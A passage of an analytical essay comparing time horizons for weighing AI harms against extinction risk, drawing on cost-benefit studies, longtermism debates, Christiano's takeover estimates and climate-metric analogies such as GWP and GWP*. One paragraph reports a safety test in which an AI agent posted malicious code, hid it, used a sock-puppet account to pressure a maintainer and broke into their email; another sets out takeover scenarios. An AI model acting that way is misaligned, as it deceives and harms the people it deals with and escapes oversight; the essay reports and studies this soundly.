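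Part of Loi and colleagues' objection is about probability. They say that expected utility theory, the standard method of multiplying outcomes by their probabilities, ideally uses only probabilities that come from repeated trials, such as a coin's chance of landing heads. That overstates the point, since economists have applied the theory to personal probabilities since the 1950s, and an insurer covering a new type of rocket has little else to use. But a figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe comes from polling experts about something that has never happened, and Loi and colleagues are right that a polled 5% seems much more reliable than it is.

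Loi and colleagues also suspect that forecasters favour risks that are easy to model over ones that build up gradually. Human rights violations, for example, could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. The researchers consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as an AI system with the wrong goals, yet longtermists give it far less attention. If the researchers are right, a longer horizon makes present harms more important. They acknowledge that empirical research would be needed to establish how common this bias is among forecasters.

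Their deepest objection is that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. Changing the horizon would not answer this objection, because anyone who holds it will not add up harms across people and years.

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one popular version of the complaint, that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. In three preregistered online experiments, 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

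That is good evidence against the claim about public concern. It is weaker evidence about money, because a grant spent on one problem can't also be spent on another, even if people worry about both. Loi and colleagues note that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research.

### Catastrophe first, for people alive today

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a case for preventing catastrophes that gives no weight to future generations. They apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules:

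1. They start with Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people. If the risk is constant, that is about 1.85% per decade.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
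3. They propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
4. They assume the package lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the low end of the official range, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
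5. Discounting that benefit for ten years at 7%, the highest standard rate, leaves $646 billion. About 80% of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The package's benefits exceed its cost even on these cautious assumptions. If it cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think is more realistic, the benefits are 20 times the cost at $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate. The argument requires an event window of only ten years and a consequence window no longer than the lives of people alive now.

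The weakest input in Shulman and Thornley's estimate is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe. They ask the reader to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They call this a low bar, but they have no data on how often such measures succeed.

AI safety and governance also account for only up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion that they itemise, and most of the rest is for pandemics. On their cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the ten-year chance of a catastrophe by about one in 65,000. To reject this spending, a sceptic would have to believe that the risk from AI is tiny or that the research achieves almost nothing.

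However, a package that passes a government's test is not necessarily everyone's top priority. If it lowers the chance of losing 5 billion lives by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that effective health charities could save 7,000 lives for $30 million, or about $4,300 each. A donor who counts every living person equally would therefore save almost 19 times as many people by giving the same money to the charities. If the package cuts the risk by 0.5 points, the charities would still save nearly four times as many. Shulman and Thornley's argument is much stronger for a government choosing between safety programmes for its own citizens.

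### How much to spend on AI alone

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks a similar question about AI only. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, though he notes that this may not have been the best response. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

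In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk. If s is the share of income they spend on reducing it, the best choice satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Dividing an official value of $10 million by the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year gives about 180 years. With a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, the product of the three terms is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of their income on AI safety.

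In the full model, each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The baseline assumes that a 1% extinction risk arrives after ten years, that half of it is avoidable, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The table shows how much GDP people should spend each year until the risk arrives, both in the baseline and when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
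|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

When the risk is further away, the yearly share of GDP spent is lower because people have more years to spend. Total spending still rises, from about 0.8 years' worth of GDP when the risk is five years away to about 2 years' worth when it is 20 years away.

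Jones then ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges, still ignoring future generations. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. But it was zero in a third of them, generally because the risk was low and hard to reduce.

Those zeros matter more for AI priorities than the average does. In Jones's equation, with his other baseline values, spending is worthwhile only when the ten-year extinction risk is above about 0.24%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, which is about 0.05% per decade if spread evenly, so optimal spending is zero. The specialists' 3% is about 0.4% per decade, which makes optimal spending about 5% of GDP, or well over $1 trillion a year in the United States. Both calculations use the same ten-year period and value of life, and neither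 gives any weight to future generations.

### Counting future generations

In a reply to Alexander's post, the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority of our time, from strong longtermism, the view that it should be the key priority. Loi and colleagues mostly criticise the strong version.

The best-known argument for the strong version, as Shulman and Thornley summarise it, has three premises: the number of people who may live in the future is enormous, their lives will be good on average, and a future with more good lives is better. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, observe that recent defences of longtermism, including those by Bostrom and by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, all appeal in some way to the astronomical scale of the far future. Some longtermists reject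 part of this argument and care more about preventing future suffering than about adding lives.

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces the case for a longer horizon to equality. If all lives matter equally, future lives matter as much as present ones, and there could be far more of them. He finds it ironic that the same principle leads some people to fight racial bias in AI and others to neglect it in favour of extinction risk.

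Longtermism would also change priorities among catastrophes. Ord estimates a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century, but only a 0.1% chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term potential in that time. He puts the corresponding risk from AI at 10%. AI is therefore about 100 times as large a risk as nuclear war for someone who cares only about permanent outcomes, but perhaps only twice as large for someone counting deaths in the catastrophe itself.

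The most common objection to a longer horizon is that nobody can predict what an action will do in a thousand years. Longtermists can reply that extinction is an exception, because humanity cannot recover from it and its effects cannot fade. That seems right about extinction, but the objection also counts against the assumption that present harms have little effect on the far future, since nobody can show that the effects of a biased sentencing system will be small in the year 3000.

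The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that a dangerous future makes preventing extinction now less valuable. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the chance of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is v × (1 − r) ÷ r. If r is 20%, the future is worth only 4v, because humanity will probably not last long whatever people do now.

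In this model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds 0.1v, or a tenth of one century's value, to the expected value of the future. The same proportional cut also adds 0.1v if r is 1%, because the expected future is longer when the risk is lower, but there is less risk to remove, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even eliminating all of this century's risk would add only one century's value.

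The result depends on the risk staying constant. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, the same cut adds 20v, which is 200 times as much. Many people who worry about AI expect a similar drop in risk. According to Alexander, longtermists tend to think that the next 100 years will bring either a disaster that ends civilisation or technology that solves most of our problems. The size of the longtermist case depends heavily on this forecast, which is about centuries for which there is no evidence yet.

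A third problem is that tiny probabilities can dominate the comparison. In the earlier table of lives lost to extinction, a million years of births came to about 100 trillion people. A project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in 10 billion would therefore save 10,000 lives on average, as many as preventing every death from Harm A for ten years. Nobody could check whether the project had lowered the chance by that much, or at all. With a 1% discount rate, the same project would count as saving about two lives.

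*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) accepts the extreme version of this reasoning, in which permanent ruin is an infinite harm and any chance of it outweighs every finite gain. But we cannot use infinite totals to rank safety projects, just as we cannot use them to rank harms that never end.

Tiny probabilities are a serious problem for strong longtermism, but not for Shulman and Thornley or Jones, who start with risks of about 1% over a decade. Loi and colleagues overlook this difference when they object to multiplying "even a 1% chance" by the size of the future, although a 1% chance of dying is a large risk by any safety regulator's standards.

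### What the positions disagree about

The table separates the three positions by four questions.

| | Present harms first | Catastrophe first, for people alive today | Strong longtermism |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the harm fall? | It is already happening | Perhaps within 5 to 20 years | Any date, if the effects are permanent |
| How likely is it? | Certain, while forecasts of takeover are too speculative to lead policy | About 1% a decade is enough | Much less than 1% may be enough |
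| Can anyone reduce it? | Yes, through law and public scrutiny | Yes, by at least a little | Yes, and even a very small cut is worthwhile |
| Who counts? | People with rights that others' gains cannot outweigh | People alive today | Everyone who will ever live |

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) suggests that people who argue about extinction disagree mainly about how the world works. The paper used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. It compared optimists with pessimists on each topic and looked for the basic disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were resolved. Of the basic disagreements about existential risk, 40% concerned causes, such as whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous one, 26% concerned forecasts, and only 11% concerned values.

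Koçak and colleagues point out that another team, which had opposing experts talk to each other for months, reached the same conclusion. But their own method compares people who think extinction is likely with people who don't. It would mostly miss Loi and colleagues' objection, since someone can accept a forecast of takeover and still refuse to trade rights against it. Podcast guests also often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer 43% of the value judgements in the arguments.

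Views about who counts are less settled than the philosophers' positions suggest. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. This gives longtermism some support, because many respondents care about future people when they think about them, but it also suggests that survey wording can change the result a lot.

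The evidence is weakest on whether anyone can reduce the risk. Jones drew his two measures of effectiveness from nearly the whole range between 0 and 100%, which is a fair way to represent not knowing. People who focus on present harms have better evidence that their problems are fixable, because a regulator can change a tax authority's rules and check what happens to the families. This is an advantage even if the harm they prevent is smaller.

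### A takeover within three years

In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, and has just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one who tried to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover.

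In an interview he gave as a private citizen to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they do not slow down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his estimate of nearly 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. That is equivalent to a constant risk of about 21% a year, which is consistent with his view that the risk is significantly higher at full speed.

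If Christiano is right, the choice of horizon hardly matters, because even the World Economic Forum's two-year period would include much of the risk. A 10% chance of a takeover that killed a tenth of humanity would mean 80 million expected deaths in a single year. Someone who thinks his figure is a thousand times too high would still expect 80,000 deaths, 80 times the yearly toll of Harm A, so the dispute is about the probability rather than the horizon.

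Christiano argues that AI systems could soon speed up AI research so much that people lose control of the systems they are producing. Companies would find it hard to pause then, because others could steal the models or the methods for building them. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts an incident Christiano used to show how AI systems already behave. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. It hid this from the code's maintainer, created a second account that posed as an ordinary user to pressure the maintainer, and broke into their email. The incident shows that an AI system can deceive people to finish a task without being told to. It is much weaker evidence that such systems could soon hold power against a government.

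The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues against short timelines in one of the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, which would give people time to develop safety measures. He says people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI systems much as email filters block spam. He also argues that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so no single developer or system should gain a lasting advantage. Ten speakers in the same collection argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

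Past forecasts give some reason to doubt predictions that advanced AI is near. Baum recalls that early AI researchers predicted human-level machines soon, and that interest in the field fell for years when those predictions failed. But recent forecasts have often underestimated progress. Shulman and Thornley cite forecasts from August 2021 for four benchmarks, on two of which AI systems had already passed the forecasters' 90% range by June 2022.

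LeCun's argument also depends on people being able to recover from mistakes. Spam filters improve because each failure does little harm and their designers learn from it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Koçak and colleagues compare with LeCun, replies that an existential disaster allows no second attempt. Whether people could recover from mistakes with AI seems to be the central question between them, and past technologies can't settle it because people survived them all.

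Christiano's estimates depend on what AI companies decide to do, so they avoid another criticism Loi and colleagues would make, that forecasts like his treat superintelligence as inevitable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano thinks the companies should stop their work on better algorithms "right now".

People who find an early takeover unlikely may still have reason to prepare for one. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at the 50 years after that. An early arrival leaves less time and so fewer people to work on the problem, which makes each extra person more useful. His model multiplies three ratios:

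value of early work ÷ value of later work = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × ratio of total effort

The relevance ratio reflects that researchers have a better idea of what will help if AI comes soon. The last ratio is the total work people would do on the later problem divided by the total on the early one. Using median guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt got 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. By this estimate, extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one, even though those colleagues thought early arrival less than a quarter as likely.

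A second model, in which work done now attracts more work later, favoured the later problem by about 1.5 to 1. The guesses varied so much that the first model gives 0.12 when the lowest are combined and 153 when the highest are. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, and that people might be neglecting the early scenarios. He gives extra weight to the near future without claiming that later harm matters less.

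### Measures that serve both ends

Several writers hope to avoid choosing between present harms and extinction risk. Brauner and Chan argue that the two share causes. One is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. For example, a health system's algorithm was meant to direct care to the patients with the greatest need, but it used past spending to estimate need and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom less money had been spent. Another shared cause is competition, which pushes companies to release systems before testing them properly.

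They recommend four measures that address both: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more funding for safety and social research relative to capabilities. Baum similarly proposes persuading more AI researchers to care about the social effects of their work, funding research that makes any AI system more beneficial, and passing policies that cover both present and future systems. Since more researchers and officials care about near-term AI, he thinks advocates should often emphasise it.

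Some policies can address both present harms and longer-term risks, but this depends on their details. A government that monitors large uses of computing power could spot a company training a very advanced model, but it would probably miss a tax authority's fraud profiling, which needs far less computing. An audit law could cover both, but auditors would still have to divide their time. If a full test of one advanced model took as much work as checking 60 hiring tools, time spent on the test would delay those checks. Brauner and Chan accept that the work on present harms and longer-term risks sometimes differs.

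Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists and governments using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would fund many of the same measures. Spending more than cost-benefit analysis justifies would achieve little, they say, because measures overlap. If safer research halves the chance that an engineered pathogen escapes, and early detection halves the chance that an escape becomes an existential catastrophe, either one alone removes half the risk, but adding the second removes only another quarter of the original risk. They do not estimate how quickly returns fall across their whole package, so their claim that cost-benefit analysis would provide "almost as much" protection is a judgement.

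Shulman and Thornley identify refuges as one kind of spending where counting future generations clearly changes the decision. Refuges in which a few people could survive a disaster and rebuild would save hardly anyone alive today, but they could keep civilisation from ending permanently. Safety alone would not lead a government that counts only present people to build them. Shulman and Thornley suggest basing the spending on what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion annually.

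Slowing AI down is a harder choice. MacAskill warns that agreement between people who focus on the present and those who focus on the future is fragile. Someone who cares only about people alive now may decide that developers should move faster, because advanced AI could greatly lengthen and improve those people's lives and the risk is small by comparison. A longtermist with the same estimate of the risk would accept a long delay to reduce it even slightly. A government considering Christiano's proposed halt to algorithm work would face that choice immediately, and everyone who might have benefited from earlier medical advances would bear part of the burden of a halt.

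## Alternatives to a single horizon and how well they fit AI

A single horizon poorly summarizes harms that occur at very different dates. Climate researchers have faced this problem with methane since 1990 and have proposed several alternatives. Governments could report results at two horizons, keep separate totals for short-lived and long-lived gases, measure temperature at one date, base the horizon on a climate goal, or score changes in emissions instead of their level. Each alternative relies on facts about gases, some of which have no counterpart in AI.

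### Two horizons side by side

In *Unmask temporal trade-offs in climate policy debates*, Ocko, Hamburg and colleagues (2017) propose that everyone who uses GWP should report the 20-year and 100-year results together, as doctors do with the two numbers in a blood pressure reading. A car that runs on compressed natural gas would score 115/80 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per unit of energy, and a petrol car 95/89. A buyer can see that the gas car causes more warming over 20 years and less over 100.

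Reporting GWP20 and GWP100 together is meant to stop people from quoting only the horizon that suits them. Opponents of shale gas often use GWP20 and its supporters GWP100, so two studies of the same fuel can reach opposite conclusions. Ocko and colleagues keep the 20- and 100-year horizons because people already use them and a search for better ones would delay the change to reporting both. They don't argue that these horizons are the best.

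Abernethy and Jackson (2021), in *Global temperature goals should determine the time horizons for greenhouse gas emission metrics*, object that someone still has to make an arbitrary choice between the two numbers. That is true when different cars score better at the two horizons. But if one car scored better at both, the buyer would not need to choose between the horizons, and a single number could not show that the car was better at both.

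The pair also doesn't show where the ranking changes. If methane explains the whole difference between the two cars, the method used earlier for the two projects gives a tie at a horizon of roughly 45 to 50 years. A buyer may find it easier to decide whether to look more than 50 years ahead than to choose between 20 and 100 years.

The World Economic Forum already publishes something similar for AI, ranking global risks over two and ten years. An AI assessor who copied the climate horizons of 20 and 100 years could miss the disagreement between horizons. In the worked example, the order at both 20 and 100 years is Harm C (the sudden disaster), Harm B (the accumulating harm), then Harm A (the ongoing one). The top-ranked harm changes at 5.6 and 161 years, both outside that range. It would be better to calculate those two times first and publish them beside the ranking.

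Zieger, Lecompte and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change metrics*, recommend plotting a product's effect on the climate year by year for up to 600 years, so that readers can choose their own cut-off. Someone assessing AI harms could do the same for fraud losses or data centre pollution over perhaps ten years, but a 600-year curve would be guesswork.

The main drawback of a second horizon is that it would take more of experts' time. In the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, an expert who rated all 24 risks would have had to supply 240 probabilities, because each risk had two scenarios and five levels of harm. A second horizon would double that. Asking about the longer period only for the most severe risks would take less time, but it would leave out slow risks that rank low over five years, which are the main reason to ask about a longer period.

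### Separate totals for short-lived and long-lived gases

Suppose two countries each promise to limit their emissions to 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, measured with GWP100. One plans to emit 40 million tonnes of long-lived gases and 10 million of short-lived ones, and the other plans the reverse. The two plans would have very different effects on temperature, although the targets look identical.

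*Indicate separate contributions of long-lived and short-lived greenhouse gases in emission targets* (Allen, Peters and colleagues, 2022) asks governments and companies to publish separate figures for the two groups of gases alongside the total. Long-lived gases, such as carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide, last about 100 years or more, while short-lived ones, such as methane, mostly last less than 20. Governments already report past emissions gas by gas under the Paris Agreement, but they almost always state future targets as a single total.

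The split matters because the two groups warm the planet in different ways. Over several decades, the calculation is approximately:

warming = (total long-lived emissions × a constant) + (change in the yearly rate of short-lived emissions × another constant) + a small term for steady short-lived emissions

The combined total alone isn't enough to work out the warming. If both countries have emitted short-lived gases at the planned rate for decades, each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent from those gases adds warming about a quarter as fast as a tonne from the long-lived group. The first country then adds warming at a rate equal to 42.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the second at a rate equal to 20 million. Under GWP20, where short-lived gases count about three times as much, the totals would be 70 and 130 million tonnes, so the second country's total would be almost twice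 the first's.

The proposal's 33 signatories include people on opposite sides of a dispute, described below, about how to score methane. Both sides agree on the physics but disagree about what is fair, and publishing the two parts doesn't require them to settle that disagreement.

Allen and colleagues say their proposal "would not preclude trade-offs" between the two groups. A stricter version puts the groups in separate "baskets" and limits or bans exchanges between them, as New Zealand does with its separate methane target. A ban can raise costs because a company can't replace an expensive cut in carbon dioxide with a cheap cut in methane.

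The argument for banning trades between the groups is that they move warming from one period to another. *Ensuring that offsets and other internationally transferred mitigation outcomes contribute effectively* (2021) gives the example of a company that emits extra methane and pays someone else to store an equal amount of carbon dioxide, measured with GWP100. The trade leaves the planet warmer for about 45 years and cooler after that. *Temporary carbon dioxide removals to offset methane emissions* (2025) suggests matching the lifetimes instead, by storing 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide for 30 years for each tonne of methane. The temperature then stays much closer to what it would have been without the trade.

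For AI, the equivalent is one budget for catastrophic risks and another for ongoing harms. A funder who kept them apart would never have to decide how many wrongly refused loans equal one expected death in an epidemic. This also partly answers Loi and colleagues' objection that calculations about hypothetical systems override people's rights today, because the two kinds of harm would never be added together.

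The drawback is that some money goes to less effective projects. Suppose a funder has $100 million, projects on ongoing harms save one life per $1 million, and projects on catastrophic risks save one per $200,000 on the best available estimate.

| How the funder spends the money | Lives saved if the estimate is right | Lives saved if catastrophe projects are ten times less effective |
|---|---|---|
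| All on catastrophic risks | 500 | 50 |
| Half on each | 300 | 75 |
| All on ongoing harms | 100 | 100 |

Splitting the budget 50:50 saves 200 fewer lives than spending everything on catastrophic risks if the estimate is right, and 25 more if it is ten times too high. The split therefore saves more lives on average only if the chance of a tenfold error is above about 89%. It also still depends on a judgment about how the two kinds of harm compare, even though nobody has to state it as an exchange rate.

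Sorting the harms is harder than sorting gases. Chemists can measure how long a gas lasts, and methane's 11.8 years is far shorter than nitrous oxide's 109, but nobody knows how long a society takes to regain trust in its news media. An assessor could instead ask whether people could undo a harm within, say, ten years, and put it in the catastrophic budget if they could not. A gradual concentration of power might then move into that budget as it became harder to reverse.

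The UK government assesses acute and chronic risks separately, but it sorts them by how quickly they unfold instead of how permanent they are. It treats AI as a chronic risk, although some of the AI disasters people fear most would be sudden.

### Temperature at a chosen date

GWP adds up the energy a gas traps over a period. The global temperature change potential (GTP) instead divides the temperature change that a tonne of the gas causes in one chosen year by the change that a tonne of carbon dioxide causes in the same year. In the formula for total harm, GTP gives the chosen year a weight of 1 and every other year a weight of 0.

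Methane's GTP100 is the 5.4 mentioned earlier, against a GWP100 of about 28. GTP suits a policy with a temperature limit, since it measures the quantity that the policy restricts. Moosmann and Herold (2023), in *Metrics for methane emissions*, point out that GTP values are more uncertain than GWP values and that the GTP date has to match the date of the temperature target. GTP also ignores everything that happens before its date, so with a date of 2100 it gives no weight to a heatwave that methane makes worse in 2035.

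Researchers can fix that by adding up the temperature change over every year to the chosen date, which brings the results close to GWP again. Over 24 years, Abernethy and Jackson get 78 for methane with this method and 75 with GWP.

An AI assessor who borrowed the GTP approach would estimate how bad a harm will be in a particular year. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey seem to have done this when they scored risks over two and ten years. This method gives earlier warning of harms that grow. In the worked example, Harm B's yearly toll passes Harm C's in year 84, but its running total doesn't pass Harm C's until year 161.

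Measuring harm only at a chosen future date fails badly for deaths. Warming from methane can be gone by 2100 because the heat escapes to space, but deaths are permanent. A ranking based on the yearly toll in 2040 would leave out everyone who died before that year.

The method works much better for conditions that last. An assessor could ask how likely it is that, on 1 January 2040, people will still be able to shut down the most capable AI systems, or that voters will still be able to remove their government. A permanent loss of control in either 2029 or 2039 would affect the answer, but might never appear in a table of deaths. Assessors could use these questions alongside a running total of harm. However, no instrument measures human control, so the answers would be opinions, and experts would need a shared definition of "able to shut down" before their opinions could be compared.

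### A horizon taken from a goal

Using GTP requires choosing a date, and Abernethy and Jackson propose a way to do so. Governments agreed in Paris to keep peak warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Abernethy and Jackson argue that if the peak matters most, a gas should be weighted by its effect at the time of the peak, so the horizon should be the number of years until then.

To estimate that date, they took every scenario in an IPCC database in which the temperature peaks this century. There were 213, from ten computer models. They plotted each scenario's peak temperature against the year of the peak and fitted a straight line:

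year of peak = 1943 + 68 × peak warming in °C

A peak of 1.5°C falls in 2045 and a peak of 2°C in 2079. The table gives the results for methane, counted from 2021, with 90% prediction intervals in brackets.

| | 1.5°C goal | 2°C goal | Standard horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in years | 24 (7 to 41) | 58 (41 to 74) | 100 |
| Methane's GWP | 75 (54 to 107) | 42 (35 to 54) | 28 |
| Methane's GTP | 41 (16 to 102) | 9 (7 to 16) | 5.4 |

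If the line relating temperature goals to time horizons is extended, a 100-year horizon would suit a goal of about 2.6°C, which no government has adopted. On this view, GWP100 undervalues methane by about a third for the 2°C goal and by nearly two-thirds for the 1.5°C goal.

Someone still has to make a value judgment, because the goal determines the horizon. But the method seems a real improvement, since governments negotiated the temperature goal in public and gave reasons for it, whereas few people ever tried to justify the 100 years. The date is less well founded than the goal, because the line summarises modellers' assumptions about future policy and doesn't follow from a physical law. The method also works only if the temperature peaks.

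A horizon that ends on a fixed date gets shorter every year. In 2026, the 1.5°C peak in 2045 is 19 years away, and the GWP formula gives methane a value of about 82. By 2040, that value would be about 111. A farmer deciding whether to build a new dairy barn would have to plan for an exchange rate that rises until 2045. Abernethy and Jackson do not say what should follow after that.

For AI, the goal might be to avoid a catastrophe until developers can reliably control systems more capable than people. The horizon would then be the time needed to reach that point. But there is no database of 213 scenarios for AI, and experts disagree widely about timing. Paul Christiano sees a high risk of takeover within three years, while Yann LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually. In the worked example, the ongoing harm ranks first with a three-year horizon, and the sudden disaster ranks first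 with a 20-year horizon. The disagreement about horizons would become a disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive, which evidence can help settle.

A more practical version takes the event window from the decision. A one-year contract to audit hiring software needs a one-year event window. A gas power station for a data centre, which might run for 30 years, needs a 30-year window. These dates are easy to look up and don't require a forecast of superintelligence. The consequence window should be longer, because a law that is in force for five years could allow something that can't be undone after it expires.

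This approach also has a drawback, because two offices whose decisions cover different periods would rank the same AI risks differently, and a minister comparing their lists would need to know why.

### Scoring changes in methane instead of the amount

The newest revision, GWP*, keeps GWP100's values but applies them differently. Methane from a steady source levels off in the air, so permanently raising the emission rate has much the same effect on temperature as a single large release of carbon dioxide. GWP* therefore scores mainly the change in the emission rate.

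Smith, Cain and Allen (2021), in *Further improvement of warming-equivalent emissions calculation*, give the current formula for methane:

score = 128 × emissions this year − 120 × emissions 20 years ago

The score is in tonnes of carbon dioxide. The formula is easier to interpret when written as 8 × this year's emissions + 120 × the change in emissions over the past 20 years. The table applies it to several emissions histories, in millions of tonnes.

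| Methane 20 years ago | Methane this year | Score under GWP100 | Score under GWP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 28 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 26 | about 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 20 | −30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 28 | 68 |
| 0 | 1 | 28 | 128 |

Steady emissions score 8 instead of zero because the planet is adjusting to past methane and is still warming slowly. To stop that warming, emissions have to fall by about a third of a percent a year, or roughly 6% over 20 years, which is why the second row scores about zero.

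The 120 comes from spreading the large dose over 20 years. Under GWP100, a new source of 1 million tonnes of methane a year counts as 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 2,800 million over a century. An earlier version of GWP* gave the same total but put 80% of it in the first 20 years. Smith and colleagues then raised the scores by 13% to match methane's radiative forcing more closely, which brings the total to 3,200 million.

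GWP* solves a problem for climate modellers. The Clean Air Task Force's *Focus on reducing methane pollution from all sources, not distractions over metrics* explains that a plan with very deep methane cuts can stay within a GWP100 budget and still miss its temperature limit, because most of the avoided methane would have left the air before the peak anyway. *A "controversial" methane metric*, a post on the blog And Then There's Physics, compares the metrics with modelled warming. It finds that GWP20 nearly always overestimates the warming, GWP100 matches it well while emissions rise but diverges when they fall, and GWP* stays close in both cases.

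GWP* causes problems when people use it to compare countries or companies. In the table, the first and fourth rows have the same emissions this year, but one scores 8 and the other 68. The country with the higher score polluted less in the past.

Rogelj and Schleussner (2019), in *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level*, call this "grandfathering", because a country's past emissions become its entitlement. Of the countries they compared, Australia had the third-highest methane emissions per person, but its GWP* score was negative and among the lowest. China and Brazil emitted much less per person but ranked near the top under GWP*, because their emissions had grown.

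Rogelj and Schleussner also tried comparing each country's emissions with an equal per-person share of world emissions instead of with its own past. Under the older GWP* formula they used, a country that steadily emits 1 million tonnes of methane a year, twice its share, would score 0 against its own past and 70 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent against its share. For countries with large herds, such as New Zealand, the choice of baseline changed the score more than tenfold. Rogelj and Schleussner concluded that people should use GWP* only for the world as a whole.

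Some supporters of GWP* have an interest in the lower scores. According to the campaign group Feedback (2024), the livestock industry has pushed to apply GWP* to countries and companies, and the US National Cattlemen's Beef Association said in 2022 that it "is the methodology we need".

Cain, Shine and colleagues (2021), in *Comment on 'Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level'*, reply that metrics should inform policy, and policymakers should decide what is fair. They argue that GWP100 can also be unfair because it overstates the warming from an old herd and understates the warming from a new one. They add that anyone who wants to show that rich countries emit more methane per person can publish emissions in tonnes of methane.

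Cain and colleagues are right about the physics, and their last point is a good one. But a score that a government uses to set targets or payments does decide who must cut emissions or pay, whatever its designers intended. GWP* estimates how a country's methane is changing the temperature, whereas the critics want to know how much cooler the planet would be if the country stopped emitting it. By the critics' measure, a tonne of methane from an old herd does the same damage as a tonne from a new one.

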